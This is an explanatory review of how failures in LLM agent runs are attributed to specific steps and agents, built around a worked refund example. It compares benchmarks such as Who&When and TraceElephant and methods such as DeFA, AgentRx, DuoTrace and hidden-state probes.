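Coverage is the share of runs that contain a correct answer at any point. Selection is the share of those runs in which the agent submits a correct answer. An agent that finds a correct proof in 80% of runs and submits it in three quarters of those succeeds 60% of the time. A better judge could raise that to 80% at most. Raising it further would require an agent that finds correct proofs in more runs.

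Fan and colleagues took eight attempts at each GAIA question and had judges choose among them. At least one attempt was right on 77.4% of the questions, but the most common answer was right on only 49.1%. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode as the judge, choosing by predicted outcome gave the right answer on 56.6% of the questions, and using step scores to choose among the attempts that looked successful gave it on 64.2%.

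This result is encouraging for step scores, but the percentages suggest a test of only 53 questions, so the gain would be just four questions. Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge of individual steps, gained only about two points in the same way.

Dahal and colleagues studied selection within a single run. In their system, "workers" attempt parts of a problem, and a "controller" reviews the results, decides what to try next and chooses the final answer. The workers and the controller use the same underlying model. The researchers compared this controller with a simpler one that makes each decision in one call, using the whole history of the run.

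Having a controller review an answer separately can work much better than asking the worker how confident it is. For proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the worker's confidence ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The controller's verdict did so 88% of the time. The difference was smaller for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and almost disappeared for GPT-5.5 on a set of long reasoning problems.

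A better verdict didn't always lead to a better final choice. Dahal and colleagues compared each submission with a random pick from the run's last candidates. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 beat the random pick by 11 percentage points with the new controller and by 3 with the simple one. On the long reasoning problems, the two controllers were about equal for Opus 4.8, and the simple one was slightly ahead for Gemini.

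The new controller improved coverage more consistently, by up to 20 points for Gemini's proofs. With the largest budgets, it scored higher in all 12 comparisons, with average gains of about four points on each benchmark. But the extra reviewing uses model calls that could have gone into the work. When Opus 4.8 had to rebuild computer programs with a limit of 400 calls, it scored 56.6% with the new controller and 62.7% with the simple one. The new controller scored higher only at 1,200 calls, by 67.2% to 65.3%.

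## What counts as the cause of a failed run?

A good judge might flag several bad steps in Run C, but a developer who wants to fix the agent still has to decide which of them caused the failure. This task, called failure attribution, means naming the decisive step and the agent or component that took it. Researchers define the decisive step in different ways, and three of their definitions each give a different answer for Run C.

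In that run, the agent opens the lamp order instead of the kettle order (step 2), skips the warehouse check (step 4) and drafts a $90 refund (step 5). A reviewing agent that sees only the draft approves it (step 6), and the first agent pays the refund (step 7). Suppose that success means refunding the kettle after checking the warehouse, and that the shop can't take back a payment.

### The earliest mistake

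Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, contains 184 failed runs by groups of agents, each with one decisive step. To test a step, the annotator imagines replacing it with a correct one and adjusting the later steps so that they are correct too. The step is a decisive error if the run would then have succeeded. The earliest such error is the decisive step:

decisive step = min { t : correcting step t, and then the later steps, turns failure into success }

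By this definition, the cause of Run C's failure is step 2. If the agent had opened the kettle order at that step and done everything else properly, it would have checked the warehouse, found that the kettle had arrived and refunded $40. Correcting step 4 would also have made the run succeed, but step 4 comes later.

This answer assumes that the agent acts ideally after the correction. The real agent skipped the warehouse check, and it might well skip it again after opening the right order. Some later papers therefore let the real agents continue. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) replaces one step with the ideal action and reruns the same agents from there. *ReCast* (2026) credits its definition to Who&When but also lets the system continue on its own after the correction. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for every step whose replacement turns failure into success, so a run can have several such steps.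 Results from these papers are hard to compare, even though all of them test a step by imagining or making a correction.

### The point of no return

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the moment at which the run can no longer succeed. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Its formal definition is:

decisive step = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

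Opening the lamp order doesn't make failure inevitable, because the agent can still notice the mistake and open the other order. Taken literally, the formula gives step 7 for Run C, because the agent could change course at any point until the money is sent.

Chen and colleagues add a rule that gives a different answer. If a later component is explicitly responsible for catching an error, the decisive step is the one where that component misses it. In their example, an agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later, so they attribute the failure to the verifier. In Run C, the reviewing agent has this role, so step 6 is decisive under this rule. The first agent had already missed a required check at step 4, but the reviewer could still have stopped the payment.

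This may be unfair to the reviewer, because the draft looked normal. If the reviewer was told to check the amount, it did its job. An annotator can't settle this without seeing what each agent was told and shown, so TraceElephant records the inputs as well as the outputs. Who&When provides only outputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases.

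*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the opposite convention. It separates the step that introduced an error from later steps that only carried it out, passed it on or exposed it. When several corrections could have rescued the run, it counts the step that introduced the error as the cause. For Run C that would be step 2 again. An experiment could show that correcting either step saves the run, but not whether the reviewer or the first agent was responsible.

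### The correction that helps this agent most

A third approach measures how much a correction improves the chances of the agent that actually failed. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, replace the agent's action at step t with a new one, a′, and sample continuations by the same agent. They compare the result with continuations that start from the agent's original action:

gain(t, a′) = success rate after a′ − success rate after the original action

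The subtraction matters because an agent sometimes recovers on a second try without help. Canale and Soulis use the gain to score models that diagnose failures, and note that an effective place to repair a run may not be the earliest cause. If the decisive step is defined as the one with the largest gain, then which step is decisive depends on how the agent tends to behave. The table applies this definition to Run C, using invented success rates.

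| Step | Replacement | Success after original action | Success after replacement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Open the kettle order | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| 4 | Look up the lamp's parcel | 5% | 85% | 80 points |
| 5 | Look up the lamp's parcel | 5% | 65% | 60 points |
| 6 | Reject the draft | 0% | 30% | 30 points |

Opening the right order helps little, because this agent usually skips the warehouse check anyway. A lookup at step 4 shows that no lamp has come back, so the agent turns to the kettle order. The same lookup works less often at step 5, because by then the agent has told the customer that her return has arrived, and it tends to stand by that claim.

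Which step counts as the cause also depends on how the evaluator scores success. If only the final refund counted, opening the kettle order would nearly always be enough for success, since the run would then end like Run B. The decisive step could therefore move from step 4 to step 2 without any change in the agent.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) asks what would have happened if the agent had decided again at step t. The model receives the same input and chooses a new action as it normally would. Everything after that step also changes, which can make harmless steps look important. For example, if the agent repeats step 1 of Run C, where it lists the customer's orders, it gets another chance to open the right one at step 2, so step 1 appears to affect the outcome. Shah therefore takes the latest step at which deciding again still has a statistically clear effect, and calls it the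 point of commitment.

Resampling and replacement can give different results when an agent consistently makes the same mistake. If it always skips the warehouse check, letting it decide again at step 4 changes nothing, even if a lookup would have helped. Resampling is good at finding decisions that went wrong by chance, but a developer who suspects a consistent fault needs to test a different action.

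### Two errors, or one that the agent repaired

Suppose the agent drafts a refund for the right kettle but enters $90 instead of $40, then selects another customer's card. Either mistake alone would make the run fail. In another run, the agent opens the lamp order, notices the mistake, opens the kettle order and checks the warehouse, but then drafts a refund of $90. The reviewer approves the draft in both runs.

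| Definition | Run C | Two errors, each enough for failure | One error repaired, one not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest mistake, ideal continuation | Step 2 | The wrong amount | Opening the lamp order |
| Failure inevitable, with duties | Step 6 | The reviewer's approval | The reviewer's approval |
| Largest gain for the same agent | Step 4 | The wrong amount, if the agent would then choose the right card | The wrong amount |

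With the ideal continuation, correcting the agent's first mistake and everything after it leads to success, even if the agent had already repaired that mistake. Taken literally, the definition then selects a mistake that did no harm. Zhan and colleagues rule this out in DeepHalluBench by telling the model that looks for root causes to find the earliest error that the agent did not correct. Adjusting only the later steps that depend on the correction also handles the repaired mistake, but it fails on the run with two errors. Correcting either the amount or the card leaves the other wrong, so the run has no decisive step.

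Under the definition based on the same agent, a repaired mistake correctly doesn't count as a cause, because correcting it brings no gain. When a run has two errors, the gain from correcting the amount depends on how often the agent would choose the right card on a new attempt. If it always chooses the wrong card, correcting either mistake alone would not rescue the run.

When only the final refund counts, run C failed because the agent both opened the wrong order and skipped the check. Avoiding either mistake would probably have prevented the failure. Shah points out that testing one step at a time is misleading in such cases. If the other mistake stays in place during the test, each mistake looks fully responsible, and the two effects add up to about twice the total effect. If the agent can avoid the other mistake on the new attempt, each looks almost irrelevant.

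Shah's remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the parties who produced it. It takes every order in which the steps could be held fixed and averages how much a given step adds to the chance of failure. If two errors cause a failure only in combination, each gets half the responsibility. Shah tested the method on an artificial model in which the correct shares add up to 0.91, and it gave the two faulty steps 0.44 and 0.45.

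But two errors that would each cause the failure alone also get half each, because whichever comes first in the order adds everything and the other adds nothing. A developer needs to distinguish these cases, because fixing one error prevents the failure if both were needed to cause it, but not if either was enough.

*FALAT* (2026) assigns roles to the steps around a suspected cause. A step can be the root cause, pass on an earlier error, show only the effects of that error, or contribute a separate error that isn't enough to cause the failure. In Run C, opening the lamp order would be the root cause, and drafting the refund would pass it on. Skipping the check would be a contributing error, since the agent also skipped it in Run B and still refunded the right item. *DeFA* (2026) still chooses one step, but when several qualify, it picks the one that most directly explains the failure, even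 if another came earlier.

### The same step can fail for different reasons

A step number tells a developer where to look but not what to repair. The reviewing agent in Run C could have approved the wrong refund for any of these reasons:

| Kind of cause | What happened at step 6 | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The reviewer saw that no lamp had come back but overlooked it | Use a better model or a fixed check |
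| Prompt | Its instructions mentioned only the amount | Rewrite the instructions |
| Tool | The warehouse tool returned the record of another parcel | Repair the tool |
| Missing information | It saw only the draft | Show it the warehouse record |
| Coordination | The first agent didn't tell it that nobody had checked the warehouse | Require this in the hand-over |
| Faulty grader | The customer had returned the lamp, and the answer key was wrong | Correct the key |

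In Run C, missing information is the best explanation. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) subdivides such failures by whether the information was missing, degraded, buried or polluted. The type affects the repair, since giving the reviewer the entire conversation would supply the missing record but might bury it. The paper accepts an explanation only if the evidence distinguishes failed runs from successful ones.

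Bad decisions by the agent explain only some failed runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced each of 95 failed runs to the event that first sent it wrong, and that event was a decision in 40 of them (42%). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise concludes that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system.

The most widely used list of failure types for groups of agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built it from runs of seven software frameworks. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers read the material first and form categories from what they find. The resulting 14 failure types fall into three groups. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describe them as follows:

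| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's instructions; having no condition for when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Failing to ask for clarification; withholding information; ignoring another agent |
| Task verification | Stopping too early; approving an incorrect result |

A summary of an early version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* reports that six experts annotated more than 200 runs. Specification problems (an earlier name for the first group) made up 42% of the failures and misalignment 37%. For the conference version, the researchers developed the taxonomy from 150 runs and released more than 1,600 annotated runs. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites the original study's finding that an LLM annotator was 94% accurate against the experts' labels.

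Run C could belong to all three groups. The agent disobeyed the policy by skipping the check, it may have needed to ask the customer which item she had returned, and the reviewer approved an incorrect refund. MAST therefore describes what went wrong in a run without showing which problem caused the failure.

Successful runs can have the same problems as failed ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found incorrect verification in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%. Part of this gap is expected almost by definition, because any check that approved the final result of a failed run must have been wrong.

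MAST's failure types also depend on the systems they came from, in which the agents share a workspace and a central coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different parties and keep their information private. Some MAST types, such as losing the shared conversation history, don't arise there, but new types do, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability the task needs.

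### How far do people agree?

Percentages of agreement can be misleading because annotators sometimes agree by chance. Researchers correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Alpha is

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues report agreement between annotators (alpha) of 0.72 on which agent was responsible for a failure and 0.64 on which step, before the annotators discussed uncertain cases. Agreeing on the agent is easier because a run has fewer agents than steps. Both figures are hard to interpret because the paper also says the runs were divided evenly among the three annotators, and it doesn't say how many runs were labelled independently by more than one of them. In Who&When, the annotators were uncertain about 15 to 30%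 of their labels.

People agree much more closely on some kinds of cause. The same summary of MAST's early version gives a kappa of about 0.88 for agreement on failure types. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a kappa of 0.929 for people's judgments of whether the agent or a defect in the task caused failures on a software benchmark. That question has far fewer possible answers than the question of which step caused the failure, and an annotator can often answer it by examining the tests.

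*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that disagreement about which step caused a failure is often legitimate. In its main example, two analysts disagree about which step was the first mistake because one thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while the other finds it acceptable to start by writing code.

The MP-Bench benchmark keeps experts' differing opinions about what caused a failure. Three experts read each of 289 failed runs and could mark any number of steps as causes. For each one, they explained what was wrong and what the agent should have done. Runs from the hand-designed system averaged 33 steps and took an expert about 31 minutes each. The shorter runs from automatically assembled teams took about 14 minutes each. The whole project took roughly 346 hours.

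| Experts who marked the step | Share of marked steps |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| One | 56.1% |

These shares imply that when one expert marked a step, any given other expert had also marked it only about 48% of the time. But agreement was hard to reach, because In and colleagues deliberately gave the experts no guidance on which point of view to take and didn't require them to choose the most important step. Three people could agree on the main cause and still disagree about many lesser ones. The results show that experts with no common definition mark different steps, but not how often they would disagree if they all used, say, the definition in Who&When.

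Two labels for the same failed run can name different steps without conflicting. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* looks for the earliest step at which a run went off course in a way that led to failure. In 88 runs from Who&When, it compares that step with the labeled decisive step, the one whose correction would have saved the run. A run can go off course before its decisive step, so the paper treats an earlier step as compatible with the existing label and counts only a later one as a conflict.

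### One label or several?

A program can compare a single label with a model's answer, so researchers can test thousands of diagnoses with little effort. A single label also gives a developer one place to start, whereas a list of ten suspicious steps may be hardly more useful than the original trace.

Researchers can also create failures with a known origin. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error, a method that produced 12,326 failed runs. Because the researchers chose where to put the error, they can label where the trouble started without relying on an annotator's opinion. The label doesn't show whether a reviewer should have caught the error later, and inserted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than those agents make themselves.

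The main objection to a single label is that a good diagnosis can count as wrong. Canale and Soulis raise this objection to existing benchmarks. In Run C, if the label was step 2, a model that recommended the warehouse lookup would score zero, even if the lookup would have rescued the run most of the time. A model trained on such labels may also learn the annotators' convention about responsibility instead of how to repair agents.

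MP-Bench ranks steps by the number of experts who marked them, and In and colleagues recommend fixing the unanimous ones first. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but agreement among experts doesn't show that a step caused the failure. Three experts can share a wrong assumption about how the agent would have continued, and a step that only one of them marked may be the one worth changing.

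Single labels are still useful when everyone knows their definition, and the best definition depends on the purpose. A developer choosing what to change should care most about the gain for the actual agent, which makes the warehouse check the cause in Run C. An auditor investigating the payment will want to know who had a duty to stop it and whether the reviewer had the information to do so. Someone collecting training examples of mistakes needs step 2, because opening the lamp order was wrong whether or not anyone caught it later.

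## How accurately can the failing step be found from the log?

Most methods of failure attribution give a language model the trace of a failed run and ask it which step was decisive for the failure. On one benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge, the best of three simple prompts found the right step about one time in seven. By 2026, two methods more elaborate than these prompts found it about half the time on the same benchmark, although long traces remained much harder.

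### Three ways to read a trace

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested GPT-4o on the 184 failed runs in Who&When, which come from 127 agent systems. In 126 of the runs, a program assembled a new team of agents for each question, and these traces have at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a system with five hand-designed agents, and their traces have 5 to 130 steps. The judge read each trace in three ways:

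- Whole trace: it receives everything at once and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: it receives one more step at a time and stops at the first one that it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: it decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

The judge did each test twice, with and without the correct answer to the agents' question. On average, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole trace and 32.1% when it read step by step. It named the right step more often when it read step by step (14.2%) than when it read the whole trace (8.7%). Binary search scored between the two on both tasks.

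The paper's random baseline for naming the failing step averages 11.6%, so reading the whole trace did worse than guessing. That baseline may be too high, because it gives a random guess a 19% chance of being right on the short traces. Chen and colleagues count an average of 9.6 model calls in those traces, and picking one of that many steps at random would be right only about 10% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to what each task requires. Naming the agent requires comparing what several agents did. In Run C, for example, the judge must weigh the first agent's skipped check against the reviewer's approval, but a judge that reads step by step may stop before the reviewer appears. The judge names the step by finding one item in a long text, which language models often do badly, and seeing one new step at a time makes this easier. Reading from the start also suits the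 benchmark, which defines the failing step as the earliest decisive error.

The researchers also combined the two methods, first using the whole trace to identify the failing agent, then checking only that agent's steps one by one. On the long traces, this raised step accuracy to 12.3%, from 7.9% for reading step by step. The combined method used nearly nine times as many tokens as reading the whole trace once.

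Accuracy at naming the failing step fell to almost zero on traces of more than 90 steps, whichever way the judge read them. When the researchers accepted any answer within five steps of the label, accuracy on these long traces rose to 43.1% for reading the whole trace and 33.6% for reading step by step. But on an average trace of 29 steps, this eleven-step window covers more than a third of the steps, so many random guesses would also fall inside it.

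Even an unreliable judge can help a developer who has many failed runs. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the cause of the most failures in Magentic-One. This is much easier than finding the failing step, since there are only a few agents to choose from, but it lets the developer know which agent to work on first.

### What the trace has to contain

TraceElephant's 220 traces, unlike those of Who&When, include the agents' inputs. Chen and colleagues used an agent as the judge, which could open parts of the trace as needed. When given the task's correct answer, the judge identified the agent responsible for the failure in 65.9% of cases and the failing step in 30.3%. Without the answer, the figures were 59.1% and 26.1%.

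The researchers then removed information from the traces. "Inputs" are the text each agent received before it acted. "Metadata" are the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design.

| What the judge could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Removing both cut step accuracy from 30% to 17%, a relative drop of 43%. The paper's figure of 76% is the same difference expressed as a gain relative to 17%.

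In Run C, for example, a judge without the inputs couldn't tell that the reviewer saw only the draft. The loss of accuracy from missing metadata may come partly from TraceElephant's definition of the decisive step, because the judge needs an agent's instructions to know which errors that agent was supposed to catch.

Developers who want to diagnose failures should therefore log each agent's configuration and the exact text that the harness sends to the model at every call, including standing instructions, earlier messages and tool results. This text can be difficult to recover later, because a harness may shorten or rewrite the conversation before passing it on. Most of each input repeats the one before it, so the software can limit the log's size by storing only the changes.

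Reading step by step lost its advantage when the traces were complete. It identified the failing step in 16.7% of the TraceElephant cases, compared with 28.1% for reading the whole trace. Chen and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step prompts grew too long for the model to use well. A developer who uses the method that worked best on Who&When could therefore get worse results after making the logs more complete.

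Early mistakes are hard to find even with the full log. Among the Magentic-One failures, the judge located 8% of the earliest decisive steps, 19% of those in the middle and 52% of the latest. A bad plan can look reasonable until another step depends on it, whereas a late mistake often leaves a visible conflict in the evidence.

### Checking constraints and following errors

Later methods process the trace before judging where the run failed. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, which first converts traces from different systems into a common format. It then uses the tools' specifications and the written policy to generate rules that a program can check, each with a condition that determines when it applies. AgentRx tests the applicable rules at each step and records every violation with the evidence for it. Finally, an LLM judge uses this record to choose the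 first error from which the run could not recover, and assigns it to one of nine categories.

In Run C, AgentRx could generate a rule that the agent must check the warehouse record before issuing a refund. It would then flag the refund at step 7, and the judge could trace the problem to the check the agent skipped at step 4. It would be less likely to flag step 2, because opening the lamp order breaks no rule. The method works much like the runtime monitors described earlier, but it applies the rules after the run, so it cannot stop an action.

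Microsoft reports that AgentRx found the failing step 23.6 percentage points more often than plain prompting did, on 115 failed runs from τ-bench, Magentic-One and a system for handling technical incidents. It also named the kind of failure correctly 22.9 points more often.

A rule violation doesn't show where a wrong value came from. *DeFA* tries to find this out by building a graph of how errors spread:

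1. A model works out how messages in the trace relate, such as which result belongs to which tool request, and adds links where a step uses something from an earlier one. It reads a long trace in segments, with summaries of the rest.
2. The model lists steps that may have violated the task's requirements.
3. It traces each suspect's sources and checks whether later steps repeated, amplified or corrected the error.
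4. A final call compares the suspects and picks the step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

In one Who&When run, the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared it with the other ranking but overlooked *Demon Slayer*. Based on that comparison, step 19 gave the answer as five films instead of six. The ranking retrieved at step 12 did contain the film, so the error began at step 16, which matches the benchmark's label.

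The researchers tested DeFA and seven other methods, including AgentRx, with three models from 2026. On all 184 Who&When runs, DeFA identified the exact failing step 49 to 53% of the time, AgentRx 36 to 40%, and a single prompt containing the whole trace 15 to 18%. DeFA averaged almost nine model calls per trace.

With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA's list of suspects contained the labelled step in 83.2% of runs, and the final call picked that step in about 63% of those, for an overall accuracy of 52.7%. When the researchers kept the same suspects but removed the links between them, accuracy dropped to 40.2%. This is good evidence that the graph itself helps the model choose among steps it has already found. DeFA still did poorly on long traces, finding only 17.2% of the decisive steps in traces with 33 or more steps.

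DeFA's diagnoses also improved the results of Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written guidance for agents. In four tests, accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks was 6 to 15 points higher with DeFA's diagnoses than with Trace2Skill's own analysis of the failures. With 100 tasks per test, the smallest of these gains could be chance, but accuracy rose in all four.

### Filtering out ordinary steps

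DuoTrace is a filter that removes most of the trace before a judge sees it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained it only on successful runs, so nobody had to label failing steps. The filter is a neural network that compresses each step and tries to reconstruct it. It uses the step's text, how that text relates to the task and to earlier steps, and which step called it. A large reconstruction error means the step looks unlike those in successful runs. DuoTrace also raises a step's score if the step looks much stranger than the one that called it.

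The filter keeps the most unusual 20% of the steps, along with the steps immediately before and after them in the chain of calls. An LLM judge then picks the failing step from these. Across six judges, the filter raised step accuracy on Who&When by an average of 7.7 points. The best combination paired DuoTrace with CORRECT, an existing method that gives the judge condensed descriptions of past errors. Adding DuoTrace raised CORRECT's agent accuracy from 62.5 to 72.3% and its step accuracy from 41.9 to 50.0%, and cut its time on the long traces from 81 minutes to 33.

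The filter's own results are harder to interpret. According to the paper, the top 20% of steps included the labelled step in 98.4% of the short traces. Those traces have at most ten steps, so the top 20% is at most two steps. Picking one of them at random would be right at least 49% of the time, yet five of the six judges named the right step in only 33 to 48% of these traces after filtering. The judges may have made poor use of the filter's ranking, or DuoTrace may divide a trace into more parts than the benchmark does.

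The gains carried over to other benchmarks, but the scores there were lower. On one set of real-world failures, DuoTrace raised CORRECT's step accuracy from 9.4% to 22.9%. It also reduced the accuracy lost when logs were incomplete. Randomly blanking out 20% of the text fields lowered accuracy by an average of 4.7 points with the filter and 8.6 points without it.

A filter of this kind selects unusual steps, which aren't necessarily wrong. Refund agents routinely open orders, so DuoTrace might discard step 2 of Run C unless the text made the mismatch with the customer's request apparent. If it did, the judge couldn't choose that step.

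### Why the scores are hard to compare

Better models have also improved the results of plain prompting. Zheng, Wu and colleagues prompted several 2026 models on part of Who&When in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found the failing step in 50.8% of the short traces. On the long traces, Sol scored 25.0% and Opus 5 scored 35.7%. These percentages imply that only 63 short and 28 long traces were tested, so one long trace changes a score by 3.6 points.

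The table includes these results and the main ones above. "Correct answer" means the answer to the agents' original task, not the label of the failing step.

| Method | Dataset | Model | Did the judge have the correct answer? | Match | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Who&When | – | – | Exact | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole trace | Who&When | GPT-4o | Average of both | Exact | 53.5% | 8.7% |
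| Step by step | Who&When | GPT-4o | Average of both | Exact | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Whole trace | Who&When | GLM-5.2 | Unclear | Exact | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Whole trace | Who&When | GLM-5.2 | Unclear | Within 3 steps | – | 68.5% |
| AgentRx | Who&When | GLM-5.2 | Unclear | Exact | 59.8% | 38.6% |
| DeFA | Who&When | GLM-5.2 | Unclear | Exact | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA | Who&When | GLM-5.2 | Unclear | Within 3 steps | – | 71.7% |
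| CORRECT with DuoTrace | Who&When | Qwen3.5-plus | Unclear | Exact | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Plain prompt | Who&When, some short traces | Claude Opus 5 | Unclear | Exact | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Plain prompt | Who&When, some long traces | Claude Opus 5 | Unclear | Exact | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Judge that opens parts of the trace | TraceElephant | Apparently GPT-4o | Yes | Exact | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Same judge | TraceElephant | Apparently GPT-4o | No | Exact | 59.1% | 26.1% |
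| Same judge | TraceElephant, outputs only | Apparently GPT-4o | Yes | Exact | 54% | 17% |
| Whole trace | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | GLM-5.2 | Unclear | Exact | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| DeFA | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | GLM-5.2 | Unclear | Exact | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Methods can't be ranked by comparing rows that differ in dataset, model, access to the answer or type of match. The dataset alone can change a score greatly. A single prompt with GLM-5.2 found the right step in 17.9% of Who&When runs and 69.7% of Who&When Pro runs. The errors inserted in Pro may stand out more than natural ones. Its traces are also short, averaging 7.5 steps, and some runs have more than one acceptable answer.

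Accepting near matches can hide most of the difference between methods. On Who&When, DeFA beat the whole-trace prompt by almost 35 points on exact steps but by only 3 points when an answer could be three steps off. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the whole-trace prompt was ahead on the looser measure, by 72.8% to 69.0%. A near match is worth little in a ten-step trace, where three steps either way can cover seven of the ten. It would be much more useful in a trace of 100 steps, because a developer could quickly read the seven around the answer.

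Having the correct answer to the task also helps. When GPT-4o read the short traces step by step, it found 25.5% of the decisive steps with the answer and 15.3% without it. A developer debugging an agent on a benchmark normally has the answer, but someone investigating a real customer's complaint may not.

Results from plain prompting vary widely. In the DuoTrace tests, GPT-5 found the right step in 18.3% of the short traces, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 50.8% on some of the same traces. The newer model is probably better at the task, but the prompts and software also differed, so it is unclear how much of DeFA's or DuoTrace's advantage over plain prompting would remain with the strongest models. Testing this would require running each method and a plain prompt with the same frontier model on all 184 runs.

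### Searching long traces more than once

Most Who&When traces fit easily into a single prompt, but those from demanding tasks may not. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that judges often settle on a plausible cause before reading enough. Their method, Continual Search, gives the judge tools for opening parts of the trace and asks for a diagnosis. Over three more turns, it tells the judge to challenge that diagnosis and look for evidence it hasn't yet examined. A control condition only tells the judge to reconsider.

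The researchers collected 50 failures whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens, about 120 times the median for the short Who&When traces. The judge had to name the kind of failure and was scored by F1, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 0.471 to 0.608 with Continual Search, but only to 0.479 when told to reconsider. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 under both conditions, so telling it to reconsider helped as much as Continual Search.

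Continual Search also did better than running the same judge four times and taking a vote. On TRAIL, a benchmark with a median of 100,000 tokens per trace, Opus 4.8 scored 0.543 with Continual Search and 0.430 with voting, and Continual Search cost about half as much. Continual Search retains what the judge has already read, so the judge can look elsewhere for evidence that independent attempts might all miss.

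Most of this improvement is in identifying the kind of error rather than locating it. On TELBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first harmful error, Opus 4.8 went from three correct answers out of 33 to five, and GPT-5.5 went from six to eight. Opus 4.8 didn't improve on the longest third of the TELBench traces.

On the short Who&When traces, repeated search lowered GPT-5.5's score from 51.6% to 43.7% and Opus 4.8's from 37.3% to 34.9%. The judge had already read nearly everything, so the extra prompts mainly pushed the judge to change its answer. It would be sensible to stop searching once no unread evidence remains.

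One more turn did help Opus 4.8 recognise when the benchmark was at fault. In the 50 long failures, it found 5% of the benchmark's defects at first. After the extra turn, it found half of them with no false alarms. A developer who trusted the first diagnosis would have spent time fixing agents that weren't to blame.

### Signals inside the model

Some researchers ignore what the judge writes and examine the numbers that it computes while reading. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Zheng and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the hidden state x at the end of a step into a score:

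s(x) = w · x + b

The weights w and the constant b are learned from training runs in which people labelled the failing step. On a new trace, the probe predicts that the step with the highest score is the failing one.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found the failing step in 47.6% of the short traces and 28.6% of the long ones. The best prompt for the same model found it in 14.3% of the short traces and 7.1% of the long ones. The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, meaning the model contains information about the failing step that doesn't appear in its answer.

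They then tried to use this information to steer the model's answer, a method they call grafting. A model's attention heads determine which earlier parts of the text it draws on. The researchers used labelled runs to find heads that tended to focus on the failing step, and separately identified the heads that most influenced the model's answer. On a new, unlabelled trace, the software selects a step by a vote across the first group and adjusts the second group to favour it. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on short traces rose from 14.3% to 30.2%.

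The probe may have learned where decisive steps usually occur or how they tend to be worded, so its success doesn't prove that the model had worked out what went wrong. Even with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, which is unlikely to solve many of the original tasks, the probe found 36.5% of the failing steps in short traces. The frontier models that Zheng and colleagues prompted directly did at least as well on short traces as most of the probes, so the weak prompting results may apply mainly to small models.

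*ReCast* reports that comparing the overall similarity of ordinary hidden states separates the failing step poorly from the others. This is compatible with the probe's results, because a probe can detect a small difference that an overall comparison would miss. ReCast trains another network on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs to make the difference larger. It beat the strongest competing method by 5.65 points on the short Who&When traces and 9.19 points on the long ones.

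Labeling takes a lot of time. The three annotators of Who&When spent about 84 hours on its 184 runs. DuoTrace works from text without step labels, and some methods do the same with internal signals. *ReCast* describes two of these methods. MASPrism looks for steps whose text has low probability under the model, then uses the attention heads to trace possible causes. OAT learns how hidden states change during successful runs and picks out steps that depart from this pattern.

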